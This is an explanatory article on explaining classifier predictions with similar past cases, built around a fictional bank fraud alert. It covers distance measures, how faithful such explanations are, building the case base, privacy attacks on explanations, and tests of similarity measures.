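# Explaining a classifier with its nearest training examples

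## Explaining a prediction by pointing to similar past cases

Case-based explanation means explaining a computer model's prediction about a new case by showing similar past cases and their known outcomes. Some researchers call it example-based explanation. It suits people such as fraud analysts, clinicians and loan officers, who have to act on predictions from models too complicated to follow by hand.

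Suppose a fraud analyst at a bank opens an alert about a €4,800 transfer, which a customer made at 2.40 a.m. to an account they had never paid before. The bank's model has given the transfer a fraud score of 0.87 on a scale from 0 to 1. Beside the score, the screen lists five earlier transfers, each with the outcome that investigators recorded and a weight showing how closely it resembles the new transfer.

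| Past transfer | Amount | Time | Recorded outcome | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | €4,650 | 02:15 | Fraud | 0.31 |
| B | €5,100 | 03:05 | Fraud | 0.24 |
| C | €4,700 | 01:50 | Legitimate | 0.19 |
| D | €3,900 | 02:30 | Fraud | 0.15 |
| E | €6,000 | 04:10 | Fraud | 0.11 |

Four of the five similar past cases were fraud, and those four carry 0.81 of the weight. The analyst must now decide whether to block the payment. This example is fictional, but *Case-Based Reasoning for Assisting Domain Experts in Processing Fraud Alerts* (Weerts, van Ipenburg and Pechenizkiy, 2019) describes a display built on the same principle for analysts at a Dutch bank.

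### Classifiers, distances and neighbours

The bank's model is a classifier, a program that assigns each case to one of a set of classes, here fraud or legitimate. Its inputs are called features, and the correct class of a case is its label. Google's introductory material for developers illustrates these terms with a spam detector. The features might include the words in an email, the sender's address and the time of day, and the label comes from users who have marked the email as spam or not. The training set is a collection of such labelled examples. During training, an algorithm adjusts the numbers inside the classifier so that its outputs match the labels as closely as possible.

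Most classifiers output a score as well as a class. Weerts and colleagues note that raw scores are often poorly calibrated, so the share of frauds among transfers scoring 0.87 may be well above or below 87%. This is one reason to want some evidence besides the score.

The new transfer is the query, the case whose prediction needs explaining. The program searches a case base, a store of past cases with known labels, usually all or part of the training set. The cases closest to the query are its neighbours, and each one's number in the table is its similarity weight. Programs often rescale these weights to add up to one, as was done here.

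Finding the closest past cases requires a measure of distance. The simplest is Euclidean, or straight-line, distance. To compute it, the program takes the difference between two cases on each feature, squares the differences, adds them up and takes the square root. If the program first rescales amount and time of day to run from 0 to 1, and the query differs from a past transfer by 0.03 on amount and 0.04 on time, the distance between them is √(0.03² + 0.04²) = 0.05.

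The same arithmetic works on numbers from inside a model. A neural network computes its prediction in layers. Each unit in a layer multiplies the previous layer's outputs by a set of weights (unrelated to the similarity weights in the table), adds up the results and applies a simple non-linear function to the sum. The list of one layer's outputs for a given input is an embedding of that input. When two transfers have nearly the same embedding, the later layers start from nearly the same numbers, even if the transfers' raw features differ.

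Evelyn Fix and Joseph Hodges devised the k-nearest-neighbour classifier, or k-NN, in 1951. It finds the k stored cases closest to a query and outputs the most common label among them. According to *Nearest Neighbors*, a page in the manual of the machine-learning library scikit-learn, the method stores the training data and does not try to construct a general internal model. *Knowledge Lite Explanation Oriented Retrieval* (Bridge and Cummins, 2005) uses a variant in which closer cases count for more in the vote. With k set to 5, the transfers in the table would produce a prediction of fraud under either rule, by four votes to one without weighting and by 0.81 to 0.19 with it.

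### From case-based reasoning to explaining neural networks

Explaining by cases grew out of case-based reasoning, a branch of artificial intelligence with roots in Roger Schank's work on memory at Yale in the early 1980s. Schank held that being reminded of earlier episodes is central to how people solve new problems. Janet Kolodner, a member of his group, then built CYRUS, a program that answered questions about the travels and meetings of the former US secretary of state Cyrus Vance. In *Case-Based Reasoning*, Aamodt and Plaza (1994) count CYRUS as the first case-based reasoning system.

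Aamodt and Plaza describe case-based reasoning as a cycle of four steps. The system retrieves the most similar past case or cases, reuses their information to propose a solution, revises the proposal after testing it, and retains the experience for future problems. In one of their examples, a physician remembers a patient from two weeks earlier with the same important symptoms, and uses that patient's diagnosis and treatment to decide about the current patient. In another, a financial consultant recalls a company in similar trouble and recommends refusing a loan.

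The fraud screen does much less than this. In *Position*, a paper that argues against case-based explanation, Dodge (2022) points out that the practice consists only of retrieval and reuse. The screen does not adapt the outcome of transfer A to the circumstances of the new transfer. The cases also contain less information than the founders of the field had in mind. Aamodt and Plaza would not call a row of feature values with a class attached a typical case, because they expected richer content and general knowledge of the domain to go with it. Their physician attends to symptoms and disregards hair colour, but a distance formula makes this distinction only if someone builds it into the choice and weighting of features.

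In 1999 Rich Caruana and four colleagues proposed using cases to explain a model that does not itself work from cases. Keane and Kenny (2019) describe the procedure in their survey, *How Case-Based Reasoning Explains Neural Networks*. Caruana's group had a neural network that predicted mortality from pneumonia. For a new patient, they took the activations of the network's hidden layer, the layer between input and output, and computed the Euclidean distance between these and the activations for each patient in the training set. The closest training patients served as the explanation. Today this would be called comparing embeddings. The 1999 paper contains no detailed results and no trial with users, so it left open whether clinicians would benefit from the procedure.

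Researchers at KAIST in South Korea developed a similar idea in a different way at about the same time. They estimated from a trained network how much each input feature mattered, then used those estimates to weight the features in a k-NN search. They stated that the network was there for accuracy and the retrieved cases for explanation. Keane and Kenny call such a pair a twin system, in which the two parts run separately on the same data and some description of what the network has learned guides the retrieval. Out of 1,102 search results, Keane and Kenny found 34 papers that fitted this definition, covering 21 distinct systems.

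Part of the attraction of explaining predictions with past cases was commercial. Nugent and Cunningham (2005), in *A Case-Based Explanation System for Black-Box Systems*, observed that most people are reluctant to use machine-learning products without some sense of the logic behind the predictions. Real cases with real outcomes are persuasive, but they can persuade an analyst to accept a wrong prediction as well as a right one.

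### Neighbours that vote and neighbours found afterwards

In the fraud example, a k-NN classifier using those five transfers would produce a score of 0.80 by a plain count, or 0.81 with the weights. The bank's system produced 0.87, so it calculated the score some other way. Suppose the bank uses a neural network, and a separate program looked up the five transfers after the network produced its score. Researchers call this kind of explanation post hoc.

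If someone changed the labels of A and B in the table to legitimate, a k-NN classifier would switch its prediction to legitimate, but the neural network, once trained, would still output 0.87. Its output would stay the same even if the bank deleted the case base.

Dodge objects that showing neighbours is a sound explanation for k-NN but for almost no other classifier. An explanation is sound, in a sense Dodge takes from earlier work, if everything in it is true of the model. Showing neighbours implies that the classifier works by comparing cases, which is false for almost everything except k-NN. Few practitioners use k-NN. In the 2021 survey figures that Dodge cites from Kaggle, a platform for data-science competitions, it had no category of its own and could account for at most 3.3% of responses. Much of the later literature discusses the same problem as faithfulness, meaning how far an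 explanation reflects what the model computes rather than how convincing it looks.

A symptom of the problem appears when the neighbours disagree with the model. If a network classifies a transfer as fraud and only one in ten of the neighbours was fraud, Dodge regards the explanation as refuting itself. Weerts and colleagues treat the same situation as useful: if many of the most similar past alerts turned out to be false alarms, the analyst has a reason to distrust this one. I̶t̶ 

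is possible to accept both positions, since they concern different questions. Disagreeing neighbours are a poor account of how the network arrived at 0.87, but they can still be good evidence about whether the transfer is fraudulent.

Designers can also remove the mismatch by using the neighbours to make the prediction. *Wrapper Boxes* (2023) uses a pre-trained language model to produce the embeddings and a simpler model, such as k-NN, to make the final classification, so the cases shown are the ones that determined the prediction.

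### What the analyst wants to know

An analyst reviewing the alert may want to know whether the transfer is really fraud, how the model computed the score of 0.87, which training transactions led to that score, and what would have to be different for the alert to go away.

Following earlier research, Keane and Kenny distinguish transparency (how a system reached its answer) from justification (why the answer is a good one). The analyst's first question is about justification and the second is about transparency. Answering one may not answer the other, since an analyst might follow every step of the network's arithmetic and still not know whether the customer made the payment. The analyst can interpret a neighbour in three ways, and the interpretation determines which question the neighbour helps answer.

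On the resemblance reading, transfer A is simply similar to the query under the chosen measure of distance, whatever model the bank runs. This similarity bears on whether the prediction is right, provided that transfers close together by this measure tend to share an outcome, which they may not. Dodge warns that the recorded features often leave out much of what matters, and gives the example of car insurance, where a driver's age and mileage are on file but tolerance for risk and drinking habits are not. Similarly, transfer C looks much like the frauds, but whatever made it innocent may be missing from the data.

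A more distant case can justify a prediction better than the closest one. Bridge and Cummins imagine a friend in a bar who wants to convince you that you are too drunk to drive. Someone of your weight who had drunk as much as you and was over the limit is a fair precedent, but someone who had drunk less and was still over the limit is a stronger one, because you have drunk even more. This argument depends on knowing which direction is worse. Everyone knows that drinking more is worse, but it is less obvious whether 2.15 in the morning is more suspicious than 3.05.

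The computation reading is that the model used transfer A in calculating the prediction. If true, this partly explains how the model reached its score. It is true of k-NN by construction but false of an ordinary neural network, which doesn't use stored cases when it makes a prediction. Caruana's procedure comes closer than a comparison of raw features because it finds training cases that produce similar activations inside the network. However, the network still doesn't use A's activations to compute the query's score.

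Transfer A has training influence on a prediction if the model would now give the query a different score had A been missing from the training set or carried another label. This reading addresses which training data produced the prediction. The direct test is to remove A, train the model again and compare the scores. *Natural Example-Based Explainability* (Poché, Hervier and Bakkay, 2023), a survey of explanations that use real training examples, describes influential instances as those with the highest impact on the state of the model. Such an instance bends the decision boundary, which separates the cases the classifier assigns to one class from those it assigns to the other.

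A neighbour can satisfy one of these readings and fail another. If A is one of thirty near-identical transfers from the same fraud ring in the training set, it may resemble the query very closely, yet retraining without it would probably change little because the other twenty-nine remain. If the bank added A to the case base after training the model, A had no influence at all. Even in k-NN, a neighbour can vote without changing the predicted class. Without A, the sixth-closest transfer would get a vote, but B, D and E would still form a majority for fraud.

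The analyst's last question, about what would change the prediction, could refer to the training data or to the transfer itself. The effect of changing the training data is a question of training influence. Changes to the transfer, such as a smaller amount or a different hour, call for a counterfactual, which Poché and colleagues define as the closest case for which the model makes a different prediction. Transfer C looks like a candidate because investigators found it legitimate. But the model's prediction for C may differ from this recorded outcome, because the model may have flagged C by mistake. The analyst would need to see the model's score for C before treating it as a case the model classifies differently.

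## Assembling the past cases

Someone first has to decide which past cases the program will search for similar ones. The obvious choice is the model's training set. Only cases in that set can have influenced the prediction through training. An analyst who wants to know which data led to a score of 0.87 therefore has to search that set, using the records and labels exactly as the training algorithm received them.

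A different collection may be better for other purposes. Weerts and colleagues, in their simulated experiments, built the case base from both the training set and the test set, the labelled cases that developers hold back to measure accuracy. Neighbours from the test set give a fairer idea of the model's mistakes, because a model usually makes fewer errors on its training cases than on new ones. Analysts could instead supply cases they know well, such as their team's investigations from last year. SimplEx, which explains a prediction with a weighted mixture of reference cases, lets the user choose those cases. Whatever the bank chooses, it should mark which cases were in the training set.

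### Wrong and missing labels

Transfer C is the only neighbour on the fraud screen labelled legitimate. The customer may really have made that payment, or may never have noticed the theft. Wrong labels often show up as a single case labelled differently from its close neighbours, but so do genuine exceptions. The bank should reopen the file before it changes or deletes anything. It helps to store the source of each label, since a customer's confirmation by phone is better evidence than the absence of a complaint.

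Consistent errors are harder to spot. If investigators always dismissed a certain scam as a customer's mistake, all five neighbours would be labelled "legitimate" and nothing on the screen would look odd. The bank would have to review a sample of closed cases to find such errors.

When the bank corrects a label after training, it should also keep the old one, because the model learned from it and a wrong label can have wide effects. Shokri, Strobel and Zick (2019), in *On the Privacy Risks of Model Explanations*, found that a few peculiar training records, especially mislabelled ones at the border between classes, strongly influenced most of the input space.

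Many past cases have no verified label. Weerts and colleagues simulate a setting in which analysts inspect only the transfers that the model flags, and they mention money laundering as a field where the true class of many cases remains unknown. Suppose a bank's history contains 100 transfers similar to the query, and investigators examined ten of them and found that six were laundering. The share of laundering is 60% among the examined transfers, but among all 100 it could be anywhere from 6%, if the other 90 were legitimate, to 96%, if they were all laundering.

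Listing those 90 as legitimate in the case base makes the query look safer only because nobody checked them. Leaving them out probably makes this type of transfer look riskier than it is. But 60% may be the right comparison for an analyst reviewing an alert, if the same rules raised the old alerts and the new one. Weerts and colleagues recommend showing unverified cases in a different colour. The bank can also investigate a random sample of transfers that raised no alert, although its analysts would spend much of their time on innocent payments.

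### Old cases, copies and gaps

Fraud schemes change, so an old transfer may be a poor guide to a new one. This can show up as a difference in the neighbours' outcomes by date, for example when the transfers from three years ago were fraud and the recent ones were legitimate. If the older outcomes match the model's prediction and the recent ones don't, the model may be out of date. Weerts and colleagues suggest colouring neighbours by age or letting the analyst filter them by date. A narrow filter leaves fewer frauds to compare with, and the newest labels are the least reliable because victims can take weeks to report a theft.

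A single event can also fill every slot on the screen. If a fraud ring sent forty nearly identical transfers in one night, the five closest neighbours may all come from that night, so an analyst who counts five frauds has seen only one scheme. Typical signs are almost equal distances, times close together and a shared receiving account. The program can group these transfers, show one with a count of the others, and use the remaining slots for different events. Grouping changes only the display, not the training set.

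However, identical rows can describe different cases. In *On the antagonism of explainability and privacy*, Müssener, Suntaxi and colleagues (2026) removed 3,848 duplicates from a census dataset of 30,162 complete rows. When they kept only the numeric features, the number of duplicates rose to 19,859, about two-thirds of the data. Most of those rows presumably describe different people with the same values for the remaining features. Each person is a separate piece of evidence, so a bank should group cases by account and event rather than by matching features.

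The opposite problem occurs when no past case resembles the query. A k-NN search returns k cases however far away they are, and Poché and colleagues warn that where training data are sparse, the retrieved cases may be too distant to be relevant. Weights that add up to one can hide this. If the weights are inversely proportional to distance, two neighbours at distances of 0.02 and 0.04 receive weights of 0.67 and 0.33, and so do two neighbours at 0.2 and 0.4. The screen should therefore show the distances next to the usual distance between a case and its nearest neighbour. With a cut-off on distance, the program can report that it found no close case. Finding close cases for a rare group of customers will require more data.

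### How resampling changes the fraud share

Fraud is rare, so developers often rebalance the training data by keeping every fraud and discarding most legitimate transfers. Suppose the bank kept one legitimate transfer in fifty. In the full history, 16 frauds and 200 legitimate transfers are within a certain distance of the query.

| Case base | Frauds nearby | Legitimate transfers nearby | Fraud share |
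|---|---|---|---|
| Full history | 16 | 200 | 7.4% |
| Rebalanced training set | 16 | 4 | 80% |

Five typical neighbours from the rebalanced set would be four frauds and one legitimate transfer, the same as on the fraud screen, but only about one in fourteen of the similar transfers was actually fraud. Rebalancing also inflates the model's score unless the developers correct for it, so the score and the share of frauds among the neighbours can match and both be far too high.

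To undo the distortion, the analyst can count each legitimate neighbour fifty times. If *s* is the fraud share among the neighbours and *r* is the number of original legitimate transfers for each one kept, then

corrected share = *s* / (*s* + *r*(1 − *s*)).

With *s* = 0.8 and *r* = 50, this gives 0.8 / 10.8, or 7.4%. The correction is very unstable with only five neighbours, since three frauds would give 2.9% and five would give 100%.

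Searching the full history is safer when the analyst wants to know whether the transfer is fraud. The rebalanced set is the right one for questions about training influence, but the screen should show the sampling rate. Some developers instead add copies of frauds, or create artificial frauds by blending real ones. The copies crowd out other neighbours, and an artificial fraud has no customer or investigation behind it, so the program should not present either as a separate past case.

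### What the neighbours reveal about people

Every real neighbour on the screen is a record about someone. Dodge points out that a record without a name may still identify a person through a combination of details such as gender, race, birth date and location. *The privacy issue of counterfactual explanations* (Goethals, Sörensen and Martens, 2022) describes an "explanation linkage attack" on systems that use real records as counterfactuals. In a linkage attack, someone who already knows a few facts about a person recognises that person's record and learns the rest. A bank's fraud analysts can usually look up customers' records anyway, so the danger is greater when explanations go to customers or outside firms.

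Even the fact that a record is in the training set can be sensitive. If a hospital trained a model only on patients with a certain heart condition, anyone who learns that a person's record was included also learns the diagnosis. A membership inference attack is an attempt to find out whether a record was in the training set.

Shokri and colleagues tested such an attack on explanations that display the most influential training records. They measured influence by retraining the model without each record. They then submitted every training record as a query and checked whether it appeared in its own explanation. With five records per explanation and about 2,000 records in each training set, this exposed 21% of the records in a census dataset, 24% in a set of dog and fish photographs, and 63% in a hospital dataset. A match proved that the queried record was in the training set, because the explanations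 contained only training records.

Some small groups were much more exposed than the average. Pictures of birds made up 0.6% of the photographs, and the attack exposed 84% of them. It also exposed all the children aged ten or under in the hospital data, although there were only about four of them (0.2% of the dataset). But in the census data, the rates for Black people (16%) and people under 20 (1%) were below the average.

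Shokri and colleagues also tried to recover whole datasets. Their algorithm sends each new query to a region where the records already found have no influence, so other records have to appear. It recovered 1,790 of 1,800 photographs but less than 5% of the census and hospital records. The number of features limits how many records this method can find, and the photographs had 2,048 features, compared with 104 and 127 in the other two datasets.

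Explanations based on similarity are easier to attack, because a k-NN search for a training record returns that record first, at distance zero. Müssener and colleagues tested this with three types of model and six versions of two datasets. With one query per person, the attack distinguished people in the training data from people outside it with 100% accuracy, compared with 50% for guessing. However, they had removed duplicate rows beforehand, and in a case base with many identical rows, a match might belong to somebody else. An attacker who has nobody's record can also submit invented cases and collect the real ones returned.

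Attacks are weaker when the attacker can only gather explanations that other people received. Babaei, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying the Privacy of Counterfactuals by Leveraging Membership Inference Attacks*, tried to infer membership from a collection of counterfactuals without access to the model. They measured success by AUC, the probability that the attack scores a random member above a random non-member, so 0.5 is chance level. When the counterfactuals were real training records, the AUC was 0.62 on Compas, a reoffending prediction dataset of 6,172 people, and between 0.51 and 0.53 on three larger datasets. Even on Compas, at a threshold that wrongly labelled 1% of non-members as members, the attack found only 1.2% of members.

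### Protecting the people in the case base

Hiding exact matches would stop the simplest attack on k-NN, but an attacker could change one value slightly and would probably still see the same record as the closest neighbour. Limiting the number of queries slows down anyone trying to collect the whole case base, but doesn't help if a customer forwards an explanation or a thief steals a stored one. Oksuz, Halimi and Ayday (2026), in *SoK*, reviewed 25 studies of attacks that use explanations and concluded that no defence works against all of them. They regard an explanation report as itself sensitive data. Differential privacy, which adds noise during training to limit what a model can reveal about any one record, does not protect a record that the screen then displays.

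One remedy for tabular data is k-anonymity, which makes values coarser until each displayed record fits at least k people. (This k is unrelated to the number of neighbours.) Transfer A might become "€4,000 to €5,000, between 2 and 3 a.m." Goethals and colleagues found that making only the explanations k-anonymous, rather than the whole dataset, gave better explanations. However, a broad range can still include cases that the model treats differently. Goethals and colleagues introduced a measure called pureness to evaluate whether the model really gives k-anonymous counterfactuals a different prediction.

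Medical images need other methods, because an image can identify the patient even after the name is removed. An attacker who already has one chest X-ray of a person can use it to find others (*Deep learning-based patient re-identification is able to exploit the biometric nature of medical chest X-ray data*). *Towards Privacy-preserving Explanations in Medical Image Analysis* (2021) requires an altered image to make sense to a clinician, protect the patient's privacy, and keep the signs of disease. Montenegro and Cardoso (2023), in *Anonymizing Medical Case-Based Explanations through Disentanglement*, separate the features that identify the patient from the medical ones and replace the identifying features. Campos, Petrychenko and colleagues, in *Latent Diffusion Models for Privacy-preserving Medical Case-based Explanations*, use an image generator to produce similar cases that are anonymous.

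An altered or generated image is not a record of a real patient, so a clinician cannot look up what happened next. Generating a case also does not guarantee privacy. Babaei and colleagues obtained their highest AUC on Compas, 0.69, with artificial counterfactuals rather than real records.

### When the training data are out of reach

Sometimes nobody can collect the training cases in one place. In federated learning, several hospitals train a shared model while each keeps its own patients' data. *Towards Case-based Interpretability for Medical Federated Learning* (2024) presents a prototype for diagnosing pleural effusion, a build-up of fluid around the lungs. The prototype generates X-rays similar to the patient's instead of fetching them from other hospitals.

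Large language models are harder to explain this way because their training data is vast and often secret. Dodge gives the example of GPT-3, which OpenAI trained on so much unstructured text that designers of explanations may be unable to search it. A bank that uses such a model to sort customers' complaints can still build a case base from its own closed files. The neighbours would show how similar complaints turned out, but not which text shaped the model. If the bank has fine-tuned the model, or trained it further on its own examples, it can study the influence of those examples but not of the original training text.

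Some developers publish their training text, so others can search it directly. OLMoTrace, a tool that the Allen Institute for AI released in 2025 for its open OLMo models, finds passages in a model's output that also occur word for word in the training data and shows the documents that contain them. Its developers do not claim that a matching document caused the output, and they caution against treating it as support for what the output says. The model could have learned the same sentence from many other pages, or from a paraphrase that an exact search would miss.

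## Choosing a measure of similarity

Once the bank has a case base, the program needs a rule for ranking the cases by closeness to the query. Two reasonable rules can show the analyst entirely different transfers. Some rules compare only what the bank recorded about each transfer, and others compare what the model did with it.

### Distance on the recorded features

The Euclidean distance between cases *a* and *b* is √Σ(*a*ⱼ − *b*ⱼ)², where the sum is over every feature *j*. It suits numerical features such as amounts. For yes/no features, such as whether the receiving account is new to the customer, a common choice is the Hamming distance, which is the number of features on which two cases differ.

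*Explaining k-Nearest Neighbors* (2025) points out that several cases can be equally far from the query, so there may be no unique set of k nearest cases. Such ties are common with the Hamming distance. Ten yes/no features allow only eleven different distances, so hundreds of transfers may tie for fifth place. Without a rule for breaking ties, such as preferring the most recent transfer, the fraud share shown on the screen could depend on the order of rows in a database.

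Bank records usually mix numbers with categories, so a developer has to decide how large a difference in euros counts as much as a difference of one hour or a change of country. Times of day also need care, since plain subtraction puts 23:50 and 00:10 almost a full day apart. *Overlooked and Underutilized* (Karolczak and Stefanowski, 2026) argues that standard distances on tabular data fail to capture functional similarity, meaning whether two cases are equivalent for the purpose of the prediction. The Heterogeneous Value Difference Metric, one of the more advanced formulas for mixed data, places two categories close together if they tend to occur with the same outcomes. Karolczak and Stefanowski consider it an improvement, but one that still describes only basic relationships among the inputs.

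Hüllermeier (2020), in *Towards Analogy-Based Explanations in Machine Learning*, is also doubtful about default distances. Features differ in importance, and the value of one can make another irrelevant. For example, the age of the receiving account matters for a transfer but not for a cash withdrawal. But a formula that accounted for all this might be too complicated for the analyst to see why it matched two cases, and Hüllermeier expects people to reject a similar case if they don't understand the similarity.

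It is also hard to say how close is close enough. Hüllermeier imagines the manager of a mathematics journal that received a B rating. The explanation points to a similar journal with a B, and the manager wonders whether their own journal differs from it enough to deserve an A. Hüllermeier proposes adding an analogy. Two other journals are alike except that one publishes 100 more articles a year and has an A, while the other has a B. If the manager's journal also publishes 100 fewer articles a year than a third journal with an A, the manager can see that 100 articles may decide the rating.

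### Two transactions on either side of a threshold

A model can treat two cases very differently even when they differ in only one feature. Weerts and colleagues give the example of a decision tree, a model that sorts cases through a series of rules. If the first rule is "amount > $10,000", two transactions that differ only in amount can end up in different branches.

For example, suppose the tree gives every transaction of $10,000 or less a fraud score of 0.05, and larger ones a score of 0.90 at night and 0.30 during the day. Suppose also that 10% of transactions exceed $10,000, 20% take place at night, and amount and time are independent. The average score is then 0.087.

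SHAP, a popular feature attribution method, divides the difference between a case's score and the average score into one contribution for each feature. The table shows the result for three transactions made at 2 a.m.

| Transaction | Amount | Score | SHAP value of amount | SHAP value of time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | $9,900 | 0.05 | −0.061 | +0.024 |
| Q | $10,100 | 0.90 | +0.549 | +0.264 |
| R | $60,000 | 0.90 | +0.549 | +0.264 |

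If the program divides amounts by $100,000, P and Q are 0.002 apart on the recorded features, while Q and R are 0.499 apart. On the SHAP values, P and Q are 0.66 apart and the distance between Q and R is zero. A search on features would therefore match Q with P, which the model classifies as harmless. A search on SHAP values would match Q with R, and the analyst would have to accept a $60,000 payment as the closest match for a $10,100 one.

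Weerts and colleagues tested four distances, all of them versions of the weighted Euclidean distance

*d*(*a*, *b*) = √Σ *w*ⱼ(*z*ⱼ(*a*) − *z*ⱼ(*b*))².

The versions differ in the values *z* that they compare and the weight *w* they give to each feature.

| Distance | Values compared | Weight of each feature |
|---|---|---|
| Feature values | Recorded features | 1 |
| SHAP values | SHAP values | 1 |
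| Globally weighted | Recorded features | Average size of its SHAP value over all cases |
| Locally weighted | Recorded features | Size of its SHAP value for the query |

Local weights can differ a lot from global ones, because a feature that matters on average may contribute nothing to a particular score. The locally weighted distance resembles the one that Nugent and Cunningham proposed in 2005. Neither kind of weighting helps with the threshold, because a weight scales differences in amount equally across the whole range, while the tree's output changes with amount only at $10,000. With Q as the query, the local weight for amount is 0.549, and the distance between P and Q shrinks from 0.002 to about 0.0015.

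The SHAP distance handles thresholds because SHAP values add up to the score minus the average score, so two cases with nearly the same SHAP values have nearly the same score. With *m* features, a SHAP distance of *δ* means the scores differ by at most *δ*√*m*. The analyst can see from the outcomes of such neighbours how often the model was right when it gave a similar score for similar reasons.

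### A simulated analyst and four real ones

Weerts and colleagues compared the four distances by simulating an analyst. They divided each dataset into training, test and production data, the last standing for transactions that arrive once the model is in use. They trained a random forest, which averages the predictions of many decision trees. Every production case that the forest classified as positive (fraud, in the fraud data) became an alert.

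For each alert, the program retrieved the *k* closest past cases. The simulated analyst's confidence that the alert was genuine was the share of positives among these neighbours, with each neighbour weighted by 1 divided by its distance. Another version of the analyst used the unweighted share. Weerts and colleagues also let the program use one distance measure to find the neighbours and another to display how close they were.

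Weerts and colleagues then ranked the alerts by the analyst's confidence and again by the forest's own score, and compared the two rankings by mean average precision (MAP), which is higher when the genuine positives are nearer the top. To calculate average precision, one goes down the ranking, notes at each genuine positive the share of alerts so far that are genuine positives, and averages these shares. If the only genuine positives are in first and third place, the result is (1/1 + 2/3) / 2 = 0.83. They averaged the results over all values of *k* from 1 to 500.

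The experiments used a real fraud dataset from a Dutch bank and three public datasets: Adult (predicting income from census records), Phoneme (speech sounds) and Churn (customers who leave a company). On Churn, Phoneme and the fraud data, the simulated analyst mostly ranked the alerts better than the forest did. On Adult, the analyst did worse on average and beat the forest only for a narrow range of *k*.

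The SHAP distance worked best for both finding and displaying neighbours on every dataset except Churn. On Churn, distances based on plain or locally weighted feature values were best for finding neighbours, and the locally weighted distance was best for displaying them. Weerts and colleagues could not fully explain why the best distance varied. The analyst who ignored distances had the worst results on all four datasets, which is a good reason to show how similar each neighbour is.

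On Phoneme and the fraud data, the analyst typically needed about 20 neighbours to beat the forest's score, so the five transfers on the fraud screen would probably be too few. Weerts and colleagues recommend running a simulation like theirs on each new problem to find a suitable range for *k*.

The simulation shows that the outcomes of past cases often contain information that the score lacks. It cannot show that a person would use this information well, because the simulated analyst applied a formula and had no other knowledge. Weerts and colleagues also showed a working version to four fraud analysts at Rabobank, who thought aloud while using it and then filled in a short survey. Their average ratings on seven-point scales were 5.64 for usefulness and 5.96 for ease of use. Their comments suggested that the display made visible their existing intuitions about which fraud rules to trust.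 Four people is a very small sample, and the test did not measure whether the analysts' decisions became more accurate.

### Comparing cases inside a neural network

With a neural network, the program can compare embeddings instead of recorded features. It can take the Euclidean distance between two embeddings, or their cosine similarity, which depends only on direction. For two lists of numbers *u* and *v*,

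cos(*u*, *v*) = Σ*u*ⱼ*v*ⱼ / (‖*u*‖ ‖*v*‖),

where ‖*u*‖ is the norm, or length, of *u*. The cosine is 1 if the lists point in the same direction, 0 if they are at right angles and −1 if they are opposite. The top of the fraction on its own is the dot product, which also increases with the norms.

A weakness of the cosine is that it can change when the same amount is added to every number. The lists (1, 0) and (0, 1) have a cosine of 0, but adding 10 to every number raises it to 0.995. The average activation of a unit in a network has little functional importance, because the next layer can cancel it out. *Evaluating Neuron Explanations* (2025) tested how well different measures match units to human concepts. Adding 1 to every activation reduced the cosine's score to nearly zero and left the other measures unchanged. The paper recommends subtracting the mean first, which turns the cosine into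 the ordinary correlation coefficient. The test did not involve retrieving neighbours, but a developer who compares embeddings by cosine could easily run into the same problem.

Another option is to compare the effects that two cases would have on training. The loss is a number that measures how far a prediction is from the label, and training reduces it. The gradient of the loss lists how the loss would respond to a small change in each of the model's parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. If the gradients of two cases point in the same direction, a training step on one would also reduce the loss on the other. The cosine similarity of loss gradients is

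cos(∇*L*(query), ∇*L*(past case)),

where ∇*L* is the gradient. Calculating a loss requires a label, and nobody knows the query's true label yet, so the program uses the class that the model predicted.

### Three tests of a similarity measure

In *Evaluation of Similarity-Based Explanations*, Hanawa, Yokoi and colleagues (2020) proposed three minimum requirements for similarity measures and tested 14 measures against them. They used two image, two text and two tabular datasets, with logistic regression (a simple single-layer model) and small neural networks.

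The model randomisation test checks whether a similarity measure depends on what the model learned. Hanawa and colleagues ranked the training cases by similarity to a query, once with the trained model and once with a copy whose parameters were random. A measure fails if the two rankings are nearly the same. In the identical class test, the closest training case must have the class that the model predicted for the query.

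The identical subclass test merged the original classes into two random groups and trained a model to tell only the groups apart. One group might contain cats and trucks. The closest training example to a cat should still be a cat, although the model never received that label. The test used only queries that the model had classified correctly.

| Measure | Model randomisation | Identical class | Identical subclass |
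|---|---|---|---|
| Euclidean distance on inputs | Failed | 0.615 | 0.644 |
| Cosine of last-layer embeddings | Passed | 0.888 | 0.636 |
| Dot product of last-layer embeddings | Failed | 0.579 | 0.284 |
| Influence functions | Passed | 0.372 | 0.309 |
| Dot product of gradients | Passed | 0.701 | 0.403 |
| Cosine of gradients | Passed | 0.996 | 0.753 |

The scores are average success rates, with a maximum of 1. Influence functions, which estimate how the loss on the query would change if a training case were removed, did badly on both class tests. Hanawa and colleagues concluded that only the gradient cosine performed well on all three tests and recommended it for practical use.

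A measure can pass the randomisation test even if its rankings change only partly when the network is randomised. On Segment, one of the tabular datasets, the rankings by last-layer cosine from the trained and random networks had a correlation of 0.60, where 1 would mean identical rankings. Much of that agreement evidently came from the data rather than from what the network had learned.

Dot products fail because a few training cases have very large norms. Suppose the query has norm 1, a suitable neighbour has norm 1 and a cosine of 0.9 with the query, and an unrelated case has norm 20 and a cosine of 0.1. Their dot products are 0.9 and 2, so the unrelated case ranks higher. On CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, training images with extremely large gradients were rare, yet influence functions and gradient dot products selected only such images. The same few images came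 up for many queries, regardless of class. When Hanawa and colleagues replaced the dot product in influence functions with a cosine, the average score on the identical class test rose from 0.372 to 0.779.

A training case tends to have a large gradient when the model is badly wrong about it, as it may be with an unusual or mislabelled transfer. Such cases can have wide influence, so a list full of them may be a reasonable answer to a question about training influence, but it is useless as a list of similar cases.

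### Neighbours that always agree with the model

The gradient cosine's near-perfect score on the identical class test is less impressive than it looks, because the test counts a success when the neighbour has the predicted class, and the gradient cosine uses that class in its calculation.

Hanawa and colleagues worked out the effect for logistic regression, where the gradient cosine equals

cos(*r*, *r*′) × cos(*x*, *x*′).

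Here *x* and *x*′ are the features of the two cases, and *r* and *r*′ are their residuals. A residual lists, for each class, the predicted probability minus the correct value, which is 1 for the labelled class and 0 for the others.

When there are only two classes and the model gives a transfer a fraud probability of *p*, the transfer's residual is (*p* − 1, 1 − *p*) if the label is fraud and (*p*, −*p*) if the label is legitimate. All residuals for fraud point in one direction, and all those for legitimate transfers point in the opposite direction. The cosine of two residuals is therefore 1 if the labels match and −1 if they don't, whatever the scores are.

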